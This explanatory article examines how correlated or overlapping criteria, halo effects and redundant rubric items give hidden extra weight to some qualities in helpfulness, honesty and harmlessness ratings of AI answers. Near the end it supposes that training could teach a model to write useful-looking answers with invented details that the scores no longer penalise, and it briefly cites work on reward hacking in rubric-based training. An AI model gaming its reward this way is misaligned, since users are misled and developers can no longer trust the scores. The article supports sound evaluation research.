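# Double counting in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness ratings: halo effects and overlapping criteria

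## How are AI answers rated for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness?

Developers and researchers rate the answers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A rater either scores an answer on each criterion or picks the better of two answers. Researchers use the results to compare models, and developers use them to train models to give more answers of the kind that scored well. Both usually want a single number for each answer, so they multiply each criterion's score by a weight, called its nominal weight, and add the products to get a composite score. Adding scores makes most sense when each criterion measures something the others don't, and it is not obvious that these three do.

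### The three criteria

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as a working definition of an "aligned" AI, one that acts in line with human preferences and values. In their definition, a helpful AI makes a clear, concise attempt at the task, asks for details it needs, and redirects ill-informed requests. For instance, it might suggest a different approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language.

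An honest AI gives accurate information. It is also calibrated, which means, for example, that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. It is open about what it knows, what it can do, and whatever it can access of its internal state. A harmless AI avoids offensive or discriminatory output, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences.

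Askell and colleagues chose these words partly because they are simple and memorable, but called the criteria "subtle and ambiguous". They thought honesty was the most objective of the three and noted that ideas of harm vary between people, cultures and situations. They also expected the criteria to conflict, especially when a user wants help with something that would hurt others. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argued in *We Need an Adaptive Interpretation of Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Principles* that the order of priority should depend on the context. The original definitions also let the criteria overlap considerably. A false answer to a factual question rarely helps much, so a rater who marks it down for honesty has a good reason to mark it down for helpfulness too.

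### Who gives the ratings

The first raters were people. Askell and colleagues showed users two answers and typically asked them to pick the most helpful and honest one, so a single choice covered both criteria. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a similar method using crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. For helpfulness, they chose the "more helpful and honest" answer, so honesty was not rated separately. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies.

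People cannot read every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict human judgements. This second model is called a reward model, or a preference model if it is trained on choices between answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any overlap in the original ratings can therefore carry over into the reward.

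A third kind of rater is the LLM judge, a language model instructed to rate AI answers. It is cheap and fast. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, point to two weaknesses of GPT-4, an OpenAI model often used as a judge. It picked the better answer in 86.0% of cases on a standard test, behind the best reward models, and it tends to favour its own answers. They used more than 6,400 human raters from 77 countries and regions instead, and asked them only how strongly they preferred one answer to another. A single overall preference has no separate scores to add, but each rater still has to weigh accuracy against clarity or tone, and the data don't record those weights.

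### Two public datasets

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is a large collection of ratings by an LLM judge. Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public sources and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave GPT-4 a written description of each score, showed it all four answers to a prompt together, and had it give a reason for each rating. To train a reward model, they averaged the four scores, so each criterion had a nominal weight of one quarter.

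They also compared GPT-4's verdicts of win, tie or loss on 400 pairs of answers with those of three human annotators. GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (54.7% to 58.1%, depending on the pair).

The four definitions overlap considerably. Cui and colleagues describe helpfulness as giving "useful and correct answers", and one of their instructions to the answering models explains it as "accurate, relevant, and up-to-date information". The rating scales overlap even more. Argilla's *ultrafeedback*, open-source code that follows the dataset's templates, has a helpfulness scale that starts at "Severely Incorrect". Its truthfulness scale measures hallucination, the invention of facts or details, and the top rating on its honesty scale is for answers that are "Correct and Confident" or express uncertainty precisely.

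A confident answer with one major factual error fits the description of a 2 for helpfulness and a 2 for honesty, and it also loses marks for truthfulness, even if it follows the instructions perfectly. An answer of "I don't know" gets a middling 3 for honesty, while a correct answer that sounds unsure gets a 4.

UltraFeedback has no harmlessness criterion, and Cui and colleagues did not set out to include conversations about safety. Many developers nevertheless train on a version that reduces the four scores to one verdict per prompt, marking one answer "chosen" and another "rejected". *Helpful or Safe?* reports that, on 500 such pairs, two general-purpose reward models matched the verdicts 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained on safety data matched them only 45.2% of the time, which suggests that the verdicts are a poor guide to harmlessness.

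Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA engaged about 1,000 human annotators in the United States to build the *HelpSteer2* dataset. At least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After heavy filtering, the dataset holds 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts. Harmlessness appears only as a separate pass-or-fail check. Honesty does not appear by name, and the closest criterion is correctness, which covers facts, hallucinations and completeness. The guidelines define helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", which is broad enough to include the other four criteria.

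Two worked examples in the guidelines show that scores on different criteria can differ or rise and fall together. The first prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. A response that gives the same answer in a full sentence also gets 4 for correctness, but only 3 for helpfulness. In the second example, a response to a request for eczema remedies blames the condition on a tainted soul, and gets 1 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence.

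For training, the HelpSteer2 team computed this composite from their reward model's predicted ratings:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on prompts from a reward model test. Complexity and verbosity got no weight. Applied to the annotators' example ratings, the formula gives "No" a score of 7.6, the full-sentence answer 6.95, and the "tainted soul" answer 2.0.

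### Variance, standardised scores and correlation

Variance measures how widely scores spread. It is the average of the squared distances between each score and the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the scores. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores average 2.87, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Coherence scores average 3.64, with a standard deviation of 0.65, because most of the answers were coherent and their scores bunch near the top.

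The same mark can therefore mean different things on different criteria. Marks can be compared by standardising them, which means subtracting the criterion's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A 2 for helpfulness becomes −0.68, somewhat below average, while a 2 for coherence becomes −2.53, far below average. Wang and colleagues standardised the HelpSteer2 composite before using it as a reward in reinforcement learning, but they did not standardise the separate criteria inside it.

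Correlation measures how closely the scores on two criteria rise and fall together. It is the average, over all answers, of the product of each answer's two standardised scores, and it ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and at 0 they have no straight-line relationship. At 0.9, a straight-line prediction from one criterion accounts for 81% of the variance in the other. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94.

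The number alone doesn't show the cause. Good answers may really have both qualities, the definitions may overlap, or the raters may let a general impression affect every score they give, which psychologists call the halo effect.

### Single answers and model averages

A correlation also depends on whether each data point is a response or a model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page presents the dataset as a table with 17 rows, one for each model, and nearly 64,000 columns, one for each prompt. About 24% of the cells are filled because only four models answered each prompt. A response-level correlation uses the individual cells, while a model-level correlation uses the 17 row averages.

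The two can differ sharply. In an invented example, three models each give two answers, one more helpful than honest and the other more honest than helpful.

| Model | First answer (helpfulness, honesty) | Second answer (helpfulness, honesty) | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Middling | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Weak | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The correlation between helpfulness and honesty is 1 across the three averages but −0.2 across the six answers. Averaging hides the trade-off within each model and leaves only the difference in general ability between models.

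Real averages partly follow the same pattern. Cui and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models had the best averages on all four UltraFeedback criteria and that larger models generally did better, although Meta's LLaMA2-Chat models did relatively well on honesty. So a high correlation between model averages is weak evidence that raters confuse two criteria when they read a single answer.

### Rubrics with many small criteria

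In addition to four or five broad scores, many researchers now use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for checking an answer. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types. Holistic rubrics give one overall judgement, analytic rubrics score each of several dimensions, and atomic rubrics break quality down into yes-or-no questions. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 use analytic rubrics. HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 clinical conversations, uses atomic rubrics written by physicians.

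Rubrics are now used in training as well as testing. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific prompt and label each by importance. In one version, an LLM judge checks every item separately, and the reward is the total weight of the items the answer satisfies divided by the total weight of all the items. "Essential" items weigh 1.0, "Important" ones 0.7 and "Optional" ones 0.3. "Pitfall" items, which an answer satisfies by avoiding a common mistake, weigh 0.9. If a rubric has one item of each kind and an answer misses only the "Important" one, the reward is 2.2 divided by 2.9, or 0.76. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other designs that give undesirable properties a negative weight.

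In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, who found fixed weights easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. With a single rating, too, the judge decides how much each criterion counts, and no formula states the weights.

Rubric items can overlap even when they are small and look more separate than broad criteria. Gunjal and colleagues want rubrics to draw on expert knowledge, cover many dimensions of quality, reflect each item's importance, and consist of items that a judge can assess in isolation. A rubric can meet all four demands and still contain two items that check the same fact. Chen and colleagues include mutual independence in their definition of a rubric, yet they report that real rubrics contain dependencies, such as items that make sense only if the answer has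 met an earlier one. A plain weighted sum ignores these dependencies. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, describe such sums as a common approach and note that each verdict contributes the same amount whatever the other verdicts are. An answer that meets two near-identical items therefore earns full points for both.

When a rater credits an answer's accuracy under both helpfulness and honesty, accuracy counts twice in the composite score. This unintentionally gives it more influence than the nominal weights suggest.

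## How does overlap give a criterion extra weight?

If every answer scored 4 for harmlessness, that criterion would add the same amount to every composite score and could not affect the ranking, however large its nominal weight. A criterion's influence therefore depends on how much its scores vary. It also depends on whether they rise and fall with the scores on other criteria.

### Effective weight

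With k criteria, the composite score S is:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ is an answer's score on the first criterion, and w₁ is that criterion's nominal weight. The derivation also uses covariance, the average product of two scores' deviations from their means. For standardised scores, covariance equals correlation. The covariance of a score with itself is its variance.

The variance of S is thus the covariance of S with S. Writing out one of the two as a sum splits the variance into one term for each criterion:

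Var(S) = w₁Cov(x₁, S) + w₂Cov(x₂, S) + … + wₖCov(xₖ, S)

Dividing a criterion's term by the total gives its effective weight:

effective weight of criterion i = wᵢCov(xᵢ, S) / Var(S)

The terms add up to Var(S), so the effective weights add up to one. The measure comes from psychometrics, where Stanley and Wang introduced it in 1968, according to Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*. Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, recommend it for checking school ratings. They expand each criterion's term like this:

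wᵢCov(xᵢ, S) = wᵢ²Var(xᵢ) + the sum of wᵢwⱼCov(xᵢ, xⱼ) over every other criterion j

The first part belongs to the criterion alone. The rest comes from the company it keeps, and this is where overlap adds weight.

If scores vary more on one criterion than another, the weights can be distorted even without overlap. Colorado's high school ratings give student growth a nominal weight of 40%, and achievement and readiness for college or work 30% each. But across 420 schools, achievement scores had almost three times the variance of growth scores, and growth had the smallest effective weight, 28.7%. When Shear and Nath standardised the scores first, growth's effective weight rose to 40.7%.

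The HelpSteer2 composite may have a similar problem. Its nominal weight for helpfulness is 1.4 times its weight for coherence, and human ratings of helpfulness have about twice the standard deviation. If the reward model's predicted ratings vary in the same way, a change of one standard deviation in helpfulness moves the composite about 2.8 times as much as a change of one standard deviation in coherence.

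Standardising criteria equalises their spread but leaves their correlations unchanged. Beauducel and Kock (2026) warn in *Purely analytic composites* against assuming that standardised criteria with equal weights contribute equally. Criteria that correlate more strongly with the others contribute more.

When nominal weights are unequal, effective weights can differ from them even without overlap, because the formula squares each nominal weight. For example, three uncorrelated, standardised criteria with nominal weights of 50%, 25% and 25% have effective weights of 67%, 17% and 17%. The example below uses equal nominal weights, so any difference between nominal and effective weights comes from correlation alone.

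### Three criteria, two of them correlated

Consider standardised ratings of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each with a weight of 1. Helpfulness and honesty have a correlation of 0.9, and harmlessness is independent of both. The variance of the composite is the three separate variances plus twice the one covariance:

Var(S) = 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.8

The covariance of helpfulness with the composite is 1.9, the sum of its covariances with itself (1), honesty (0.9) and harmlessness (0). The covariance for honesty is also 1.9, and for harmlessness it is 1. Dividing each by their total, 4.8, gives effective weights of 39.6%, 39.6% and 20.8%, although the formula weights all three criteria equally. Weights of one third each would give the same percentages because the common factor cancels.

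| Correlation of helpfulness and honesty | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 0.9 | 39.6% | 39.6% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |

When scores are independent, a good mark on one criterion often makes up for a poor mark on another. This rarely happens when the scores have a correlation of 0.9, because an answer that does well on helpfulness nearly always does well on honesty too, so both marks move its composite score in the same direction.

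If helpfulness and honesty were one quality under two names, an even split would give that quality half the weight and harmlessness the other half. Listing it as two criteria would raise its share to two thirds even if the two were uncorrelated. Their correlation raises it further, to 79%, just under the 80% that two identical criteria would get.

Harmlessness may also conflict with the other two criteria, for instance when a refusal is safe but useless. If its correlation with each is −0.3, the variance of the composite falls to 3 + 2 × (0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3) = 3.6. The covariance of harmlessness with the composite is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, so its effective weight is only 11%, while helpfulness and honesty have 44% each. Its weight is low because answers that score higher on harmlessness tend to score lower on the other two.

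### Two models that change places

The extra weight can decide which of two models comes first. These invented scores are in standard deviations from the average:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Honesty | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmlessness | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Sum of all three | **1.6** | 1.4 |
| Mean of helpfulness and honesty | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| That mean plus harmlessness | 0.6 | **1.2** |

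Suppose model A leads model B by an average of 0.8 on helpfulness and honesty, which are correlated, and B leads A by 1.4 on harmlessness. A wins if the three scores are added, because its total lead of 1.6 on helpfulness and honesty is larger than B's 1.4, but B wins if helpfulness and honesty are averaged into one criterion. The winner changes whenever one model's lead on harmlessness is larger than the other's average lead on helpfulness and honesty, but less than twice as large.

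Merging the pair loses little information, because at a correlation of 0.9 the mean of the two scores captures 95% of their combined variance. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares correlated criteria to two blood tests for inflammation, CRP and ESR. A doctor should not treat high results on both as independent evidence.

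They also derive an upper limit on how often a weighted sum of criteria prefers the worse of two answers. The limit falls as the following ratio rises:

(combined signal)² / (variance of the combined error)

Adding a second, equally informative criterion doubles the signal-to-noise ratio if the two criteria's errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is only 4/3.8, or about 1.05, times what it is with one criterion. The second criterion then doubles the weight on what the two measure but adds only about 5% to the evidence.

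### A general impression in every rating

The halo effect can link all the criteria at once. In a simple model, a rater forms a general impression H of an answer, and each rating mixes that impression with something specific to the criterion:

xᵢ = λH + √(1 − λ²) uᵢ

The impression H and the specific parts uᵢ are standardised and mutually uncorrelated. The loading λ sets how strongly each rating depends on the impression. Its square, λ², is both the impression's share of the variance in a single rating and the correlation between any two ratings.

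Adding k ratings with equal weights adds the impression k times, which contributes kλH to the sum and k²λ² to its variance. The specific parts vary independently, so their variances simply add up to k(1 − λ²). After dividing top and bottom by k, the impression's share of the composite is

kλ² / (kλ² + 1 − λ²)

| Number of criteria | Share when λ² = 0.1 | Share when λ² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
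| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 36% | 83% |
| 30 | 77% | 97% |

An impression that accounts for half of each rating accounts for five sixths of a composite of five ratings. Even a weak impression accounts for most of the composite if there are enough criteria. Splitting a broad judgement into more criteria can therefore strengthen a halo effect, unless it also makes raters separate the criteria better. To hold the impression's share of the composite at 50% while going from one criterion to five, its share of each rating, λ², would have to fall from a half to a sixth.

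Effective weights do not show this problem, in which one impression drives most of the result. Every criterion in the model has the same correlation with every other, so each of five criteria has an effective weight of exactly 20%, the same as its nominal weight.

Psychometricians call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to show why longer tests are more reliable. The questions in a mathematics test have mostly mathematical ability in common, so adding questions makes the total score reflect that ability more closely. The arithmetic is the same for ratings, whether they share a real quality of the answer or a prejudice of the rater.

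### One requirement listed several times

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) includes "redundant criteria" among nine ways a rubric can fail. Its example is an essay rubric that gives 5 points for clear writing, 5 for clarity of prose and 5 for writing that is easy to understand. Removing one item would change the points but hardly change what the rubric tests.

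Repeating a criterion doesn't change the ranking if the rubric tests nothing else, because all the scores scale together. It can distort the ranking when another requirement competes with the repeated one. If someone added 5 points for accuracy to the essay rubric, which already gives 15 for clarity, a clear but wrong essay would get 15 points out of 20 and an accurate but muddled one would get 5.

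*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers to a question about longer hours. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative but makes a recommendation, which satisfies three overlapping criteria. When all the criteria are weighted equally, the less informative answer scores higher.

A hypothetical rubric has five equally weighted items: one for benefits, one for drawbacks and three for a recommendation. An answer that explains both sides but recommends nothing scores 0.4, and one that only makes a recommendation scores 0.6. If the recommendation counted once, the first answer would score 0.67 and the second 0.33.

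Overlap increases a requirement's share of the score's variance more than its share of the points. Suppose half of all answers meet each of the three distinct requirements, independently of the others. Because the three recommendation items always agree, their total has three times the standard deviation of a single item, and therefore nine times the variance. The recommendation then accounts for 9/11, or 82%, of the score's variance but only 60% of the points. If it were listed once, it would have a third of the points.

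This matters in training as well as in ranking. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares a group of answers to the same prompt. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Only reward differences within the group affect training, so a requirement that accounts for most of those differences provides most of the training signal.

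The rubrics in their training data contain many items that nearly repeat each other. One rubric has 16 items for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. Three of the items check whether the answer says that the injury becomes less common after about age five. One of the three also requires the reason, and another requires the information to be in its own section.

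They then measured how correlated the items in such rubrics are, using 16 answers to each of eight science questions. Dropping half the items at random removed only 20% of the variance of the reward, whereas it would have removed half if the items were uncorrelated. Eight questions is a small sample, and the items could be correlated because they repeat each other, because of a judge's halo effect, or because some answers really are better in most respects.

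Yazdani and colleagues came closer to isolating repetition by first adjusting for each answer's estimated overall quality. Among the pairs of items with the most similar wording, redundant verdicts were still 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points more common than chance would predict. Similar wording seems to produce some double credit, but the excess is much too small to suggest that most similarly worded items are copies.

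Language models that write rubrics also produce exact copies of criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes criteria from the viewpoint of several roles. Different roles can produce the same requirement, and a single role's list sometimes contains identical criteria. The method deletes exact duplicates but keeps paraphrases, partly because merging them could reduce their influence on the verdict. A requirement's weight therefore depends partly on how many paraphrases it has, whether or not it is especially important.

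### Limits of the measure

A criterion's effective weight depends on the answers being scored as well as the formula. Suppose the prompts in the running example change but the formula and scoring scale don't. Almost every answer to everyday requests is harmless, so harmlessness scores would vary less. If their standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.2, the effective weight of harmlessness would drop from 21% to 1%. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the standard deviation might instead double to 2, which would raise the effective weight to 51%.

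Effective weights also differ between single answers and model averages. In the previous section's example of three models, helpfulness and honesty had a correlation of 1 across models but −0.2 across answers. If we added an independent harmlessness score and standardised all three scores at each level, harmlessness would have an effective weight of 20% for model averages and 38% for single answers.

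Effective weights can even be negative. If harmlessness has a correlation of −0.6 with both other criteria, its effective weight is −8%, and the other two have 54% each. More harmless answers then tend to have slightly lower composites, even though harmlessness has a positive weight in the formula. Paruolo and colleagues object that a negative number cannot be a portion of the variance. They prefer a measure that equals the squared correlation between a criterion and the composite when the relationship is linear.

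In one example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration when rating staff. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are independent of both. Teaching then counts almost three times as much as publications when measured by squared correlation with the overall rating, and 1.7 times as much when measured by effective weight.

Neither figure is wrong, because correlated components have no single correct division of the variance they share. Carlson (2014) proves in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* that a component's unique contribution to a composite's variance is unambiguously defined only when the components are uncorrelated. Otherwise someone has to decide how to divide the shared variance, and effective weights split it evenly.

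In the running example, honesty's apparent influence depends heavily on which measure is used. Its effective weight is 40%, and its squared correlation with the composite is 75%. But if helpfulness and harmlessness were held fixed, the remaining variation in honesty would account for only 4% of the composite's variance. The first two figures are much higher mainly because honesty is correlated with helpfulness.

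Correlation between criteria does not change how much the composite score rises when only one of them improves. Paruolo and colleagues point out that the nominal weights in a weighted sum set the rate at which one criterion can compensate for another. In the running example, a model that becomes one standard deviation more harmless, with nothing else changed, gains one point, whatever the effective weight of harmlessness. But a change that raises both helpfulness and honesty by one standard deviation adds two points, so training on the composite favours improvements that count towards both criteria.

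## When is a correlation between criteria double counting?

If a model's answers become more accurate, its scores may rise for both helpfulness and honesty. The composite score may count one improvement twice, or the answers may have improved in two ways. The correlation between the criteria can be the same in both cases, so identifying double counting requires knowing why the scores rose together.

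### Four sources of correlation

A halo effect in the rater can make ratings correlate. For example, an answer might solve a hard equation correctly and then cite a paper. A rater who admires the mathematics may give full marks for honesty without checking that the paper exists.

A surface cue such as length can also raise several ratings. Raters often prefer longer answers, and a long answer can seem more useful and better informed even when the extra paragraphs add nothing. The cue may create a general impression that influences each rating, which is a halo effect, or it may mislead raters separately on each criterion.

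A third source of correlation is a common cause in the thing being rated. A more capable model may know more medicine, so it gives more useful advice and makes fewer false claims. Both improvements are real, so a perfect rater would record both.

Finally, the criteria may overlap in meaning, as they do in UltraFeedback. There, a false date can lower an answer's scores for both helpfulness and truthfulness, however careful the rater is.

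Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, analyse the same problem in ratings of people. Headaches and dizziness can occur together because of a common cause, such as a brain injury, whether or not anybody rates them. "Punctual" and "reliable" partly overlap in meaning, because both depend on how late a person usually arrives, though "reliable" also covers things like returning what one has borrowed. A correlation due to overlapping meaning arises only when somebody uses the words to make a judgement.

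They also describe cases in which one quality affects another. For instance, a person who gets into fights may lose jobs more often. Similarly, an answer that marks a drug dose as uncertain may lead the user to check the dose, so the answer's honesty makes it more useful.

Pooled ratings on different criteria will also be correlated if some raters are generous on every criterion and others are strict, even if the answers are equally good. A single LLM judge that is equally generous to every answer doesn't cause this problem, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the correlations between criteria.

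Each mechanism can produce a correlation by itself. Suppose helpfulness and honesty ratings share only accuracy, which correlates at 0.8 with helpfulness and 0.9 with honesty. The two ratings then correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If they instead share only the rater's general impression, and it has the same correlations with each rating, the result is still 0.72. Leising and colleagues conclude that any correlation between two ratings probably reflects a mixture of mechanisms.

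### Where the halo effect comes from

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He first noticed it in ratings of employees at two industrial companies, and found it again when army officers rated their subordinates. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives Thorndike's figures for 137 aviation cadets. Ratings of the cadets' intelligence correlated at 0.51 with ratings of their physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character.

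Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even". Physique has little obvious connection with intelligence, yet the ratings of the two correlated nearly as highly as those of intelligence and leadership. Thorndike inferred that the officers thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior, and let that feeling influence every rating. The inference is plausible, but judging the correlations "too high" requires some idea of how high they should have been.

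In the research review *Ubiquitous Halo* (1981), Cooper used the term "illusory halo" for correlation that raters add. Researchers contrast it with "true halo", the actual correlation between the qualities rated. One explanation for illusory halo is that raters who have forgotten what a person did may fill the gaps with their beliefs about which qualities usually go together.

Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, list three ways in which a halo effect can arise:

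- A general impression can influence every rating.
- One striking feature, such as neat handwriting, can dominate the rater's view.
- The rater may fail to distinguish between the criteria, perhaps through tiredness or unfamiliarity with the guidelines.

A rater's failure to separate two criteria is easy to confuse with overlap in what the criteria mean. If the guidelines separate helpfulness from honesty and a rater ignores the difference, the rater has made an error. If the guidelines define both in terms of accuracy, a rater who follows them will produce correlated scores, and training raters better won't remove the correlation.

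The wording of criteria can also encourage a halo effect. Leising and colleagues argue that a rater's attitude affects a rating to the extent that the wording of the item expresses approval or disapproval. They cite an experiment by Pettersson and colleagues (2012) in which people rated themselves on sets of four descriptions, such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". The main factor in the ratings grouped favourable descriptions together even when they had opposite meanings, such as "assertive" and "modest".

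In another study they review, Bäckström and Björklund (2016) made the wording of a personality questionnaire more neutral. The strength of the general factor, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.53 to 0.27. "Helpful", "honest" and "harmless" are words of praise, so ratings on them may be more prone to this effect than ratings of verbosity or complexity, which HelpSteer2 also collects. But both studies concern personality, so they don't show how large the effect is for AI answers.

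### Why the correlation alone cannot show error

Unless the qualities rated are truly independent, the observed correlation combines the true correlation with whatever the rater adds. A small change to the previous section's model of a general impression shows the problem. There, each rating mixed an impression, which accounted for a share λ² of its variance, with a part specific to the criterion. Now let the specific parts record the real qualities of the answer, with a true correlation of ρ, and let the impression be unrelated to them. The correlation between the two ratings is:

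observed correlation = λ² + (1 − λ²)ρ

Very different combinations give the 0.9 of the running example:

| Impression's share of each rating | True correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.9 |

The raters are perfectly accurate in the first row, while in the last they score two unrelated qualities almost entirely from a single impression. The effective weights of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are the same in all four cases because they are calculated only from the observed scores.

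In the running example, harmlessness is uncorrelated with the other two criteria, but a general impression could still be affecting the ratings, because safer answers may really be less helpful and less informative. If the true correlation of harmlessness with each of the others were −0.43, and an impression accounted for 30% of the variance in every rating, the two effects would cancel and the observed correlation would be zero.

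Random error also lowers correlations. If the true correlation is 0.9 and independent random error makes up 30% of the variance of each rating, the observed correlation is only 0.63. Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, note that several studies had found true correlations higher than the observed ones. So even when the observed correlation is modest, the true one may be higher, and the ratings may still contain a halo effect.

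The true correlation may also have only a weak effect on the observed one. Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, had participants rate sets of videotapes whose true correlations differed widely. Only extreme differences between sets reliably changed the correlations between the ratings.

Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, reviewed the traditional view that halo error is common, inflates correlations and does harm, and judged every major part of it wrong or problematic. They recommended that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes, partly because such measures mix true and illusory halo, which they thought were impossible to separate in most practical settings.

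Eckes and Jin disagree with that last claim. They used a statistical model to detect raters who treat all criteria as equally difficult when other raters award high marks less readily on some than on others. In one of their two studies of a German writing exam, the model identified three of the 12 raters as possibly subject to illusory halo. But it fitted the data no better than a simpler model without halo effects, so the evidence for those three cases is weak. The method also needs more information than a correlation, because it depends on several raters and on criteria that differ in difficulty.

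### Two harms or two measurements?

Even a perfectly accurate correlation doesn't show whether a composite counts something twice. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options by scoring them on several objectives, would first ask what each objective is meant to value. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues list "non-redundancy", meaning no double counting and no partial overlap, as one mark of a good set of objectives. They use correlations to find objectives that might overlap, which they then expect the decision-makers to discuss.

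On this view, double counting means valuing one consequence twice. Two criteria can be perfectly correlated and still concern different consequences. Suppose a town is choosing a power station, and the stations that emit more carbon dioxide also emit more soot, in exact proportion. The town can count both emissions without double counting, because carbon dioxide warms the climate and soot damages people's lungs.

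Dropping one of two correlated criteria can change the decision. Suppose a town is choosing between a clean power station and a dirty one. The dirty station scores one point worse on carbon dioxide, one point worse on soot and 1.5 points better on cost. With equal weights, the clean station wins by half a point. If the town drops soot as redundant, the dirty station wins by half a point, and the total leaves out the damage soot does to people's lungs.

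For measurement purposes, the soot figures contain no new information, because the carbon dioxide figures predict them exactly. The town could save the cost of measuring soot and get the same ranking, but it would have to double the weight on carbon dioxide, because soot should still count.

That shortcut fails when somebody builds a station with a filter that removes soot but not carbon dioxide. AI training can cause a similar problem because it changes the answers a model gives. Helpfulness may predict honesty well in the original answers but poorly after training, especially if the model learns to write useful-looking answers with invented details. If the honesty criterion had been deleted because of the earlier correlation, nothing in the score would penalise those invented details.

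The measurement view is more persuasive when several criteria are indicators of one underlying quality, like the two blood tests for inflammation in the previous section. If helpfulness and honesty ratings are both meant to estimate "overall quality", a correlation of 0.9 means that each predicts 81% of the variance in the other, and some of the remaining 19% is likely to be random error.

Eckes and Jin also point out that halo effects reduce the separate information in each score. A decision analyst may have good reasons to value honesty separately, but an honesty rating that mostly repeats the rater's general impression does not measure honesty. The extra weight meant for honesty then goes to that impression.

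The four sources should therefore be judged differently. A halo effect or a misleading surface cue gives weight to something that nobody meant to reward, so it is a fault even when the criteria are separate in meaning. A common cause in the answers needn't be a fault, because the user may get two real benefits. Overlap in meaning is double counting if two criteria credit the same consequence, unless the designer intended their combined weight.

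### Honest answers that are also helpful

Double counting is hardest to judge when users value the truth. For example, a user might ask whether a herbal remedy can replace insulin. If one answer says it can't and explains the danger, while another says it can, a careful rater will prefer the first for both helpfulness and honesty. It isn't obvious whether that answer's accuracy should count twice.

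The same feature of an answer should count under both helpfulness and honesty if the two criteria protect different things. Helpfulness might cover the effect on the user, such as avoiding a dangerous mistake. Honesty might cover not misleading people, which a developer may value in itself or because the public needs to be able to trust the model's other answers. A false answer that hurts nobody would still be bad under the honesty criterion.

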